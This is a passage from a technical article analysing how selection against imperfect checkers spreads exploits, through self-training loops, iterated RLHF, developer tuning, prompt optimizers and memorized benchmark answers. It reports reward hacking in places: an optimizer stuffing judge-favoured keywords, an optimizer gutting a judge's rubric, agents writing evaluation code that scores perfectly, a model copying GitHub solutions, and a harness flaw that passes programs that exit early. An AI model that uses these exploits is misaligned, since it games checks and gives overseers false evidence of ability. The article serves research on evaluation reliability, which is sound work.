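If the checker accepts a share $V$ of the answers, it takes $1/V$ draws on average to get an accepted one. One draw from the new generator therefore replaces a search of about 5 draws on the first problem and 91 on the second.

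With a graded score, the exploits' share can keep growing. If exploits get the highest scores and the developer keeps the top tenth of all outputs, their share rises from 1% to 10% to 100% in two rounds. A milder preference for high scores leads to the same result more slowly. In the last column below, the developer weights each accepted answer by $e^{\text{score}}$, and exploits score one point more than correct answers.

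| Round | Pass/fail, 20% correct | Pass/fail, 0.1% correct | Top tenth kept | Mild preference, 20% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 91% | 10% | 12% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 91% | 100% | 27% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 91% | 100% | 50% |

Developers may also give hard problems extra weight. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training set. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 answers to each of the two problems above. Without a cap, 20 of the 221 accepted answers are exploits, or 9%. A cap of ten per problem raises the share to about 48%, because nearly all the answers kept for the hard problem are exploits. With only 64 draws, the cap makes little difference, because the hard problem rarely yields more than one accepted answer.

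In STaR, when the model failed a problem, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and then trained the model on that reasoning as if it had received no hint. When Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, they got many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning. Guessing can also produce such solutions. One of STaR's benchmarks has five options per question, so a random guess passes one time in five, regardless of the reasoning.

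In real loops, unlike in the worked example, later rounds can help even with a pass/fail checker. Singh and colleagues' largest model solved 41.9% of math test problems after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. This is probably because what a model learns on one problem helps it on others, so it starts to produce accepted answers to more problems. On programming, a second round made test results worse while training results kept improving. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 programming problems.

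Both groups fine-tuned the original model in every round, not the latest one. Earlier selection still carries over through the data, because the latest generator produces the new examples. If distillation were exact, the starting weights would make no difference. In practice, starting from the original model gave similar results to starting from the latest one on the training task, and clearly better results on a second programming benchmark.

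### What repeated filtering converges to

The loop can also run without any developer intending it. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per request, users enlarge their favourite, and a public dataset collects the enlarged ones. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when new models train on such picks. In their model, a user sees $K$ candidates and picks candidate $x_k$ with probability

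$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{r(x_j)}}$$

where $r$ is the user's score. One round makes no candidate more than $K$ times as likely, which is the same ceiling as for best-of-n. When $K$ is large, $t$ rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning from the original generator with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1/t$, even though nobody has set a penalty.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the process converges to the original distribution restricted to its highest-scoring outputs. In the worked example, a pass/fail checker gives all accepted answers the same top score, so their relative proportions stay the same. If a graded score ranks exploits highest, only exploits remain.

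They also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the score was a classifier's probability that the image showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes within ten rounds. They then used the highest probability the classifier assigned to any class. This score doesn't explicitly favour any class, but the class proportions still grew increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

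Mixing in data from a fixed reference distribution can stop this drift. Let $\lambda$ be the number of curated examples per reference example. If $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, the KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds

$$-\log\left(1 - \lambda(K-1)\right)$$

With four candidates per pick and one curated image for every five reference images, the limit is 0.92 nats. The same recursion also limits each output's probability to at most $1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$ times its reference probability, or 2.5 times in this example. An exploit that starts at 1 in 1,000,000 would stay below 2.5 in 1,000,000, no matter how many rounds follow. But the condition is strict, since with 64 candidates per pick it allows fewer than one curated example for every 63 reference examples.

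Smaller amounts of reference data may not be enough. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of loop, adding a limited amount of real data did not undo the effects of malicious curation. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' tastes drift toward what the model shows them. Under this assumption, an output with an early advantage eventually takes over unless the share of reference data is large enough.

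A checker with mistaken beliefs can still improve a poor generator for a while. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this in linear regression, where the generator estimates a set of coefficients $\theta^*$ from a little real data and then produces synthetic data from its estimate. The checker has its own idea of the coefficients, $\theta_c$, and accepts a data point $(x, y)$ if

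$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

where $r$ sets how strict it is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Refitting on the accepted points pulls the estimate toward $\theta_c$. Let $e_k$ be the average squared distance between the estimate and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds. Yi and colleagues proved that, with a suitable procedure,

$$e_k \le \rho^{2k} e_0 + \text{sampling noise}$$

for some $\rho$ below 1. The noise term disappears as the number of accepted points per round grows, so the generator ends up with the checker's beliefs, right or wrong. A stricter checker gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

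Suppose the true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 11, the generator's first estimate is 7, and each round closes half the gap between the generator and the checker. The generator's estimates are then 9, 10, 10.5, 10.75 and so on. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds and then climbs back toward 1. The best time to stop is after round 2, but the checker rates each new estimate higher than the last, so its ratings can't be used to find that point.

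In simulated regressions with a biased checker, the estimates converged to the checker's value over 60 rounds. Yi and colleagues also trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and had a second network select the most realistic tenth of its output in each round. After 40 rounds, a standard measure of image error had reached 21.2 at best, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real digits. With weaker checkers, the gains stopped early or reversed. In a third test, a small language model learned to summarize news over 15 rounds, and its scores rose and then levelled off.

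Only the regression experiment tests the convergence claim directly. The summarization test had no biased checker, because it chose examples by comparing them with the same reference summaries that defined success. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau in the digits test could also come from the small initial dataset. The proof uses a specially arranged set of inputs. Sheen and Zhou (2026) point out in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that this arrangement reduces the problem to a series of one-dimensional ones.

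Sheen and Zhou drew the inputs at random and assumed a checker that measures errors exactly. Even then, stricter filtering didn't always help. If the generator's answers vary little around its mistaken estimate, the checker mostly accepts inputs on which the estimate was already accurate, so the generator learns little. With enough random variation and a strict enough threshold, the initial error shrinks geometrically when fine-tuning updates all the parameters. If it updates only some of them, a threshold that is too strict can increase the error, because too few examples pass the filter.

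### How much the checker's precision matters

The *precision* of a filter is the share of accepted outputs that are good. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of precision by changing the filter and keeping the training method fixed. A model with 14 billion parameters wrote complete small video games from one-paragraph briefs. A strict filter accepted a game only if it launched without errors. A lenient filter opened the project and quit, ignoring errors in the code. The lenient filter accepted 887 of 888 candidates, and the strict filter accepted 73.

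One round with the strict filter raised the share of the model's games in unfamiliar genres that launched cleanly from 8.8% to 13.6%. The same number of examples from the lenient filter gave 8.6%. Three strict rounds raised the share to 42.2%. On four tasks that the starting model never solved in 32 attempts, Zhou and colleagues equate one draw from the final model with 25 to 35 draws from the starting model.

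The true objective is a game that launches and also follows its brief. As assessed by a separate judge not used in training, the number of such games improved from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 candidates, but the number that launched grew proportionally faster. If the two sets of figures describe comparable samples, the share of launching games that followed the brief fell from about 57% to 34%. The newly launching games may have had harder briefs, so this is not necessarily exploitation, but the fall does mean that a launch had become weaker evidence of a good game.

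In a second experiment, on programming problems, Zhou and colleagues controlled precision directly by training a smaller model on a fixed number of programs and varying the share that passed all the tests. Accuracy on new problems rose almost exactly in proportion to precision, by 7.4 percentage points when every program was correct, 3.6 when half were and 1.9 when a quarter were.

Wrongly rejecting correct programs had almost no effect on filtered self-training. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, as long as the developers could fill the same number of places with the rest. Replacing a quarter of the programs with incorrect ones lowered it by 1.6 points. With GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from earlier, wrong rejections harmed the model's results on its training problems more than wrong acceptances did. The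 filter only leaves out a wrongly rejected program, while GRPO penalizes the model for writing it. The difference on new problems was in the same direction but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

More sampling helped only with a strict filter. Zhou and colleagues raised the number of candidates per problem from 8 to 32 and kept the training set the same size. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points with a filter that required programs to pass all tests. With a filter that accepted programs passing at least half the tests, but not all, the gain was 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

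The proportional harm from errors in the experiment is milder than the takeover in the worked example, probably because the incorrect programs were ordinary failures, which are less likely than an exploit to share a pattern that the model can learn, and because the precision tests lasted one round. The tests therefore provide little evidence about a loop that repeatedly rewards the same exploit.

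Developers can raise a filter's precision by looking for its mistakes before training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an attempt to do this on SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks. Language models from two families examined repairs that had passed the tests, and the researchers turned confirmed counterexamples into 493 new tests on 143 tasks. Two researchers then checked 15 of the repairs judged wrong, without seeing the verdicts. One agreed with the verdict in 10 cases and the other in 12. The search covered only eight samples per task from the base model, so it could easily miss an exploit that becomes common only in later rounds.

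Checking the reasoning as well as the answer is another way to raise precision. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested this on school mathematics. The filter recomputed the arithmetic in each solution, checked for contradictions between steps, and enforced simple rules such as no negative numbers of people. It rejected one solution that gave the right answer, 45, but contained the error $9 \times 5 = 50$. In the first round, it rejected about 34% of the solutions with right answers.

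| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Right answer and sound reasoning | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

With the answer-only filter, the share of right answers that also had sound reasoning stayed flat or fell slightly. This fits the pass/fail example, in which filtering on the answer can't separate good reasoning from lucky guesses. The reasoning filter did better despite keeping a third fewer examples in the first round. However, the experiment covers only one model and one kind of problem, arithmetic, which is unusually easy to recheck.

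The reasoning filter has a loophole, because its arithmetic check passes any solution that contains no arithmetic the program can read. At first, about 22% of right-answer solutions passed the check this way. Selection by that check alone should have raised their share to about 26% in one round, but by round 5 it had dropped to 12%. So a loophole doesn't always spread, even when the arithmetic check favours it. The other checks or changes in the model's style may have lowered the share.

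### Retraining the checker between rounds

All these filters share a limit, which *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) describes for false beliefs. If the generator makes a mistake nearly every time, it produces almost no alternatives for the filter to keep. Fixing the checker at that point may be too late to help.

The problem is especially clear when the checker is the generator's own majority vote. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a model answers each question many times and earns a reward for agreeing with the most common answer. Reward accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80% as the answers grew more alike and training reinforced the errors they shared. It stayed above 90% when the researchers also trained the model to judge solutions and dropped questions on which it rejected the majority answer.

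With a learned reward model, developers can collect new human judgments on the generator's latest outputs and retrain the checker on them. This is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (*iterated RLHF*). An exploit that scored highly in one round can get a low score in the next. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this process. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. The checkers were much smaller reward models, mostly with 70 million parameters, and the generator had 410 million.

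In the first round, the true score collapsed once the generator had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as each round started from the original generator. The checker's scores also came much closer to the true ones. Training the checker on the judgments from all rounds worked better than using only the newest judgments or a fixed-size sample. Averaging several reward models could not replace the extra data, at least with the smallest checkers. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

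Wolf and colleagues also compared three ways to start the generator in each round:

- **From the original generator.** Every round began with the model as it was before any reinforcement learning. This was the most reliable method, but it gave up whatever useful progress earlier rounds had made and so limited the possible gains.
- **From an interpolation.** They averaged the weights of the previous round's starting model and its final model. Results improved steadily on average, but runs that had badly over-optimized didn't recover.
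- **From the latest generator.** Training simply continued. The generator over-optimized again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth.

A better checker therefore didn't reliably repair a generator that had already learned to exploit an older checker. This was partly because long training had made the latest generator's outputs less varied, so it rarely produced the better answers that the new checker would have rewarded. The KL penalty didn't move the generator back toward its earlier behavior either, because in the second and third methods it measured divergence only from the generator at the start of the current round.

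STaR and ReST-EM restart the weights but train them on examples from the latest generator. Wolf and colleagues' first method also restarts the weights, but it uses the old outputs only to improve the checker, not as examples for the new generator to imitate. Each round's generator therefore reflects only one round of selection, while the checker retains what it learned from every round.

The results come from small models and simulated judges, and the ranking may depend on model size. With checkers of 160 million parameters, interpolation did considerably better, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match or overtake restarting after more rounds. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) reports a similar benefit from retraining for a model that learns to answer questions with a search engine. Reward hacking appeared when the reward model stayed frozen, and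 retraining the reward model during the loop greatly reduced it. In the third round, the researchers added a small amount of real verification data to test whether a stronger reward model could raise the limit on progress. They recommend using the model's own data for most of the training and saving the real verification data for the final rounds.

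## Developers who tune while watching the checker's scores

Selection can also shape a generator without any training. Before a release, developers usually try several prompts, random seeds, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), training checkpoints and *scaffolds* (the surrounding code that gives a model its tools and controls when it retries). They score each version with the checker and keep the best. This is a best-of-n search over whole systems, done over weeks and often by hand. Nobody counts the discarded versions in the released system's search budget.

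The developer's choice also lasts, whereas an exploit picked by best-of-n affects one answer to one question. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. Limiting the number of edits doesn't help much, because one added line can change a model's behaviour more than a long addition does.

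### Two hundred configurations

Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts with 10 seeds each, and all 200 configurations are equally good, so their measured scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. The highest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks that much better than it is. If every configuration would pass half of all possible test cases and the developer measures each on 100 cases, one standard deviation is 5 percentage points and the winner scores about 64%. With 10,000 cases, it scores about 51%.

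The only harm in this example is that the developer misjudges the system's quality. When the configurations do differ, noise can also lead the developer to choose a bad one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) found in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* that the damage is usually mild, but in about 10% of cases the chosen settings did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried.

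The limit on best-of-n also applies to choosing among configurations. Suppose the developer draws the 200 configurations at random from a large pool, and the exploit from the running example makes up 1 in 1,000,000 answers on average across that pool. The expected exploit rate of the chosen configuration is then at most 200 times higher, or 1 in 5,000. A best-of-100 search with that configuration could return the exploit up to 2% of the time, but counting only the 100 draws in the search log would give a limit of 1 in 10,000.

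### What fresh test cases can't reveal

The measured score of configuration $j$ has three parts:

$$\text{score}_j = t_j + b_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $t_j$ is the configuration's true quality, $b_j$ is the checker's average error on its outputs over all possible test cases, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the chance variation from the particular cases used. Fresh test cases change $\varepsilon_j$ but not $b_j$, as long as the same checker scores them. If the checker overrates answers that open confidently, and the winning prompt asks for confident openings, the prompt will keep that advantage on any number of new cases.

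If the three parts are independent and normal, picking the top score raises each part in proportion to its variance. Suppose true quality and checker error each have a standard deviation of 2 points across the 200 configurations.

| | 100 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the luck | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Winner's lead over the average configuration | 15.8 | 7.9 |
| Part due to luck, which vanishes on fresh cases | 12.0 | 0.2 |
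| Part due to better true quality | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Part due to checker error, which remains | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The larger test set removes nearly all of the luck from the winner's score but doubles the checker error in it. With less noise, the developer selects more accurately for whatever raises the checker's score, including the checker's mistakes. If someone then tested the winner on fresh cases with the same checker, almost the whole lead would remain, even though about half of it would come from checker error.

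### Why adaptive choices are worse than a fixed list

So far the developer has written down all 200 configurations before looking at any score. For a fixed list of $k$ versions and $n$ test cases, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound on the luck. The probability that any measured score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 200 versions and 1,000 test cases, all the scores are within 6.7 points of their true values with 95% confidence. With 20,000 versions, the margin grows only to 8.2 points.

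Developers rarely work from a fixed list, though. They look at the scores, guess what helped and choose the next version accordingly. The bound then no longer applies, because each new version depends on the test cases through the earlier scores.

In an extreme example, a developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 200 random answer sheets to a test of 1,000 yes/no questions with hidden answers. The best sheet scores about 54%. The developer then flips every answer on the sheets that scored below half, and takes the majority answer across all 200 sheets for each question. After the flips, the sheets average only about 51.3%, but the majority vote combines their small advantages and scores about 64%. On any other questions it would still get half right. With 2,000 random sheets, the vote would score about 87%, while the best single sheet would score about 55%.

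In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) compare how many samples an analyst needs to estimate $m$ quantities accurately from the same data. The number grows with $\log m$ if the list of quantities is fixed in advance, but may grow in proportion to $m$ if the analyst chooses quantities based on earlier estimates and relies on plain averages. A single round of such adaptivity is enough to cause the problem, as in the voting example. Blum and Hardt note a similar effect in ordinary competition leaderboards, whose worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

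Both groups designed ways of releasing scores that limit this error. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a holdout set that analysts can reuse safely if they query it only through a special algorithm. These methods keep the scores close to what the checker would report on unlimited data, but they don't correct the checker's own errors.

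Adapting to the scores also weakens the ceiling on exploits. Suppose the developer divides the same 200 tries into 20 rounds of ten variations, starting each round from the previous winner. Each round multiplies the ceiling by ten, as in repeated best-of-n training, so it rises from 200 times the original exploit rate to $10^{20}$ times, which is too high to rule anything out.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) contains an unusually full record of this kind of tuning. Schröder trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict what short programs print. There were four series of experiments, and Schröder designed each later series after seeing the earlier results on the same 889-question exam. In the final series, the first round of training raised the number of right answers on that exam from 12 to between 92 and 131. On a freshly drawn exam of 2,340 questions, that round raised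 accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%. The second and third rounds added 5.0 and 2.9 points there.

Schröder attributes most of the vanished gain to how the project built the first exam, from questions that the untrained model had failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the scores would have risen anyway. It is unclear how much reusing the exam added. Retraining one model on identical data with a new seed also produced a "significant" improvement, gaining 87 questions and losing 57. The project's right answers came from a program interpreter, so the checker had essentially no systematic errors for the fresh exam to miss.

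### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Developers can also tune their models on a public leaderboard while keeping most of their attempts private. On Chatbot Arena, users ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there and could choose to publish only the best one. They traced 27 of the private variants tested between January and March 2025 to Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterward, and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for image tasks.

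To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Finally, they simulated the benefit of testing many variants, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

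LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, picking the best of 50 tests raised the rating by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the effect faded as new votes came in. It also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to mark its model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

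The intervals in the experiment with identical copies were about ±20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would look about 20 points better than it is. This overestimate is smaller than the simulated gain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* but large enough to change a model's rank, and it would shrink with more votes. Neither side is neutral, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

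LMArena is probably right that fresh votes remove the luck. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it separates luck from real differences between variants and argues that the differences are not a problem because a benchmark should help people pick the best model. This is true if users' votes are the true objective, but if they stand in for something else, such as accuracy, a variant that wins votes through its style will keep winning them from new users.

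Some indirect evidence suggests that the Arena rewards something fairly specific. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark built to resemble the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge instead of human votes, so the result may not carry over to the real leaderboard.

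### Automated tuning

A developer working by hand might try a few dozen versions. A *prompt optimizer* automates the work. A language model rewrites a prompt, the system runs with the new version, and the optimizer keeps that version if the score improves. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running such loops for contract review and code assessment.

In one loop, a judge compared the system's reasons for flagging a contract clause with a human reviewer's reasons. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the optimizer arrived at a prompt that added a standard preamble full of those keywords to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at identifying defects. In another loop, a software error had reversed some of the human labels, so correct warnings about missing tax clauses counted as mistakes, and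 the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

In the oddest case, a judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the optimizer replaced its entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then stopped producing ratings in the expected format, so the scoring program silently filled in a 3 each time. Those 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop selected the placeholder prompt as the best, and only a human audit caught the problem.

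Fresh cases from the same process would not reveal any of these failures. In Wahi's largest test suite, tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for it and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The similar gains suggest that luck played little part, although the held-out gain amounts to only two cases. But the same language model judged both groups, so the comparison can't rule out that the prompt had adapted to the judge.

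Luck was a bigger problem when Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on only 15 code directories. The judge exactly matched the reference ratings 80% of the time on those directories and 51.9% on all 54. Part of that gap may come from the labels, because engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 directories and a model had rated the rest.

Wahi's examples come from one engineer's projects, mostly from single runs, so they don't show how common such failures are. *PrefPO* (2026) gives a rough estimate. A language model flagged 86% of the prompts from an optimizer called TextGrad as attempts to game the evaluation, and 37% of those from the paper's own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, in one case apparently because the prompt asked for a reply in English and the grading criteria didn't mention language. The difference between the two optimizers is therefore more informative than either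 figure alone. Small test sets are also common in this work. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 tasks and a noisy judge to choose its winning prompt, and acknowledges that this inflates the winner's score.

*Research agents* extend the search from prompts to whole programs. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), from a group mostly at Meta, describes agents that write and improve machine learning programs for past contests on the competition site Kaggle. An earlier system chose its final program by scores on *validation data*, the examples set aside for comparing versions. Choosing by the real test score instead would have raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Earlier researchers had blamed this gap on overfitting.

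Hambardzumyan and colleagues found a different cause. When agents split the data and reported scores themselves, the final programs ranked around the 57th percentile of human competitors after 24 hours of search and no higher after 72. With fixed data, hidden labels and an outside program doing the scoring, they rose from the 72nd percentile to the 76th. Picking the final program on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as picking it on untouched data. So the agents had hardly memorized the validation data, and the earlier lack of improvement came mainly from noisy, inconsistent scoring. Some agents had also written evaluation code with bugs that gave a perfect score on any split, which an outside evaluator would expose but new data would not.

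Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found even less overfitting. Their agents developed models for eight tasks, from image classification to reward modelling, making up to several hundred attempts per task. The agents saw only a validation score for each attempt, and these scores stayed close to those on held-out data throughout. A second agent, without access to the validation data, then tried to reproduce each improvement from a description of at most 32 tokens. It matched or came within 5% of the original in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short can't hold much information about particular validation examples, so most of the gains had to come from methods that work in general.

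The same agents overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. This advantage disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short description.

### Why reused image benchmarks held up

The best-known evidence against adaptive overfitting comes from image classification, where researchers had tuned models against the same two test sets for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but each percentage point gained on an old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If years of tuning had fitted models to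 the old tests, the most recent models should have lost the most. The researchers instead attribute the drop to slightly harder images. An earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had reached the same conclusion about tuning on CIFAR-10.

Competition results are more mixed. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that final Kaggle scores frequently revealed significant overfitting to the public leaderboard. But Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the one competition they examined, and Bertran and colleagues summarize a later analysis of over 100 competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Ordinary contestants don't seem to do anything like the voting trick, even though it is possible.

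One reason is that models in a field resemble each other. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, argue that similar models largely get the same test images right and wrong, so chance affects their scores in much the same way. In the 200-configuration example, a correlation of 0.75 between the noise in any two scores would cut the expected inflation of the winner's score from 2.7 standard deviations to about 1.4. Other researchers have suggested that tests with many possible labels are harder to overfit, and that people learn less about a test if they only check whether a model beats the previous best.

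These results are reassuring about the risk of choosing a version that scored well by luck, and they should also hold for prompts and scaffolds when the test set is large and the versions are similar. They are much weaker evidence that tuning is safe when the checker can be exploited. Recht and colleagues copied the original labelling process, so a classifier that had learned a quirk of that process would have kept its advantage on the new images. Image benchmarks also offer little to exploit, because a classifier outputs one label and the test compares it with a fixed answer. A reward model or a language model judge scores free text, where there are many more ways to earn a high score without doing the task well.

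The argument from short descriptions has the same limit. Wahi's keyword trick, which is to begin every explanation with terms that the judge scores highly, fits easily into 32 tokens. A fresh agent given that instruction could reproduce the high score on new cases if the same judge scored them. The reproduction test of Bertran and colleagues would therefore catch an agent that had memorized validation examples but pass one that had found a general weakness in the judge.

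## Checker weaknesses learned from pretraining data

A generator can favour outputs that exploit a checker even if nobody has ever run the two together. Developers pretrain language models on huge amounts of public text and code, including test harnesses (programs that run tests and report the results), benchmark repositories with their solutions, bug reports on simulators and proof assistants, and accounts of how earlier models cheated. People have already searched many public checkers for flaws, and a model can learn what they found without making any scored attempts itself.

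### Answers, flaws and habits

A generator may have memorized the answers to particular tasks. This makes each memorized answer much more likely on its own task and changes little elsewhere. A memorized answer that works is harmless if someone only wants the task done, but it is an exploit if the aim is to measure ability, because it passes the checker without showing that the generator has that ability.

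A generator may instead know a specific flaw, for example that some harnesses count a program as passing if it exits before the tests run. Or it may have a general habit of looking for shortcuts when a task gets hard. Knowledge and habit combine in the probability of an exploit:

$$p = P(\text{tries a shortcut}) \times P(\text{the shortcut works} \mid \text{tries one})$$

The habit raises the first factor, and knowing the flaw mainly raises the second. Suppose both start at 1 in 1,000, so their product is the 1 in 1,000,000 from the running example. These figures and the others in this table are invented.

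| Generator | Tries a shortcut | Shortcut works | Exploit per draw | Exploit wins best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Habit only | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Knows the flaw | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
| Both | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 99% |

Knowledge of a checker's flaw applies to every task that checker grades, while a habit carries over even to checkers absent from the training data.

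### Memorized fixes

The best evidence on memorized answers comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from public Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Given a task number and a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a fix, including the line numbers.

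OpenAI published examples but no overall rate. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts reveal each bug report piece by piece and look for details in the model's replies that the prompts hadn't contained. Every model tested showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled concrete parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

A model's memory of its pretraining data matters more when the tests are flawed. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found that 35.5% had tests so narrow that they rejected many correct repairs. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report. Another task requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the bug report. On that task, GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's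 release notes roughly when the parameter had appeared. A best-of-n search with such tests would discard correct repairs and return ones the model remembered.

To test how much agents depend on familiar code, Chen and colleagues changed names, reordered files and rewrote some passages without changing the program's behaviour. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points for three models tested on the full set, and by 14.4 points for a fourth tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. Changing the names alone accounted for most of the drop in the first three models.

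GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models, solved the same share of 110 tasks created after its release with or without the disguise, as expected if memory explained the earlier drop. However, it solved only 19 of the 110, so a proportional drop would have meant just four or five fewer solved. Familiarity with a project also isn't cheating in itself, since a programmer who knows the code finds the faulty file faster too.

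There is some evidence against word-for-word recall on other benchmarks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' passing solutions with the original changes and found too little overlap for verbatim copying. A model could still remember which function to change and write its own version, which comparing the text would not reveal.

Agents can also look up the answer during the test, which is easy to mistake for recalling it from training. The containers for SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, accidentally included later versions of the code. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6% when these were removed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) describes a frontier model that copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. Sealing the test environment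 prevents this kind of copying but does not remove what the model learned in training.

### Recognizing the test

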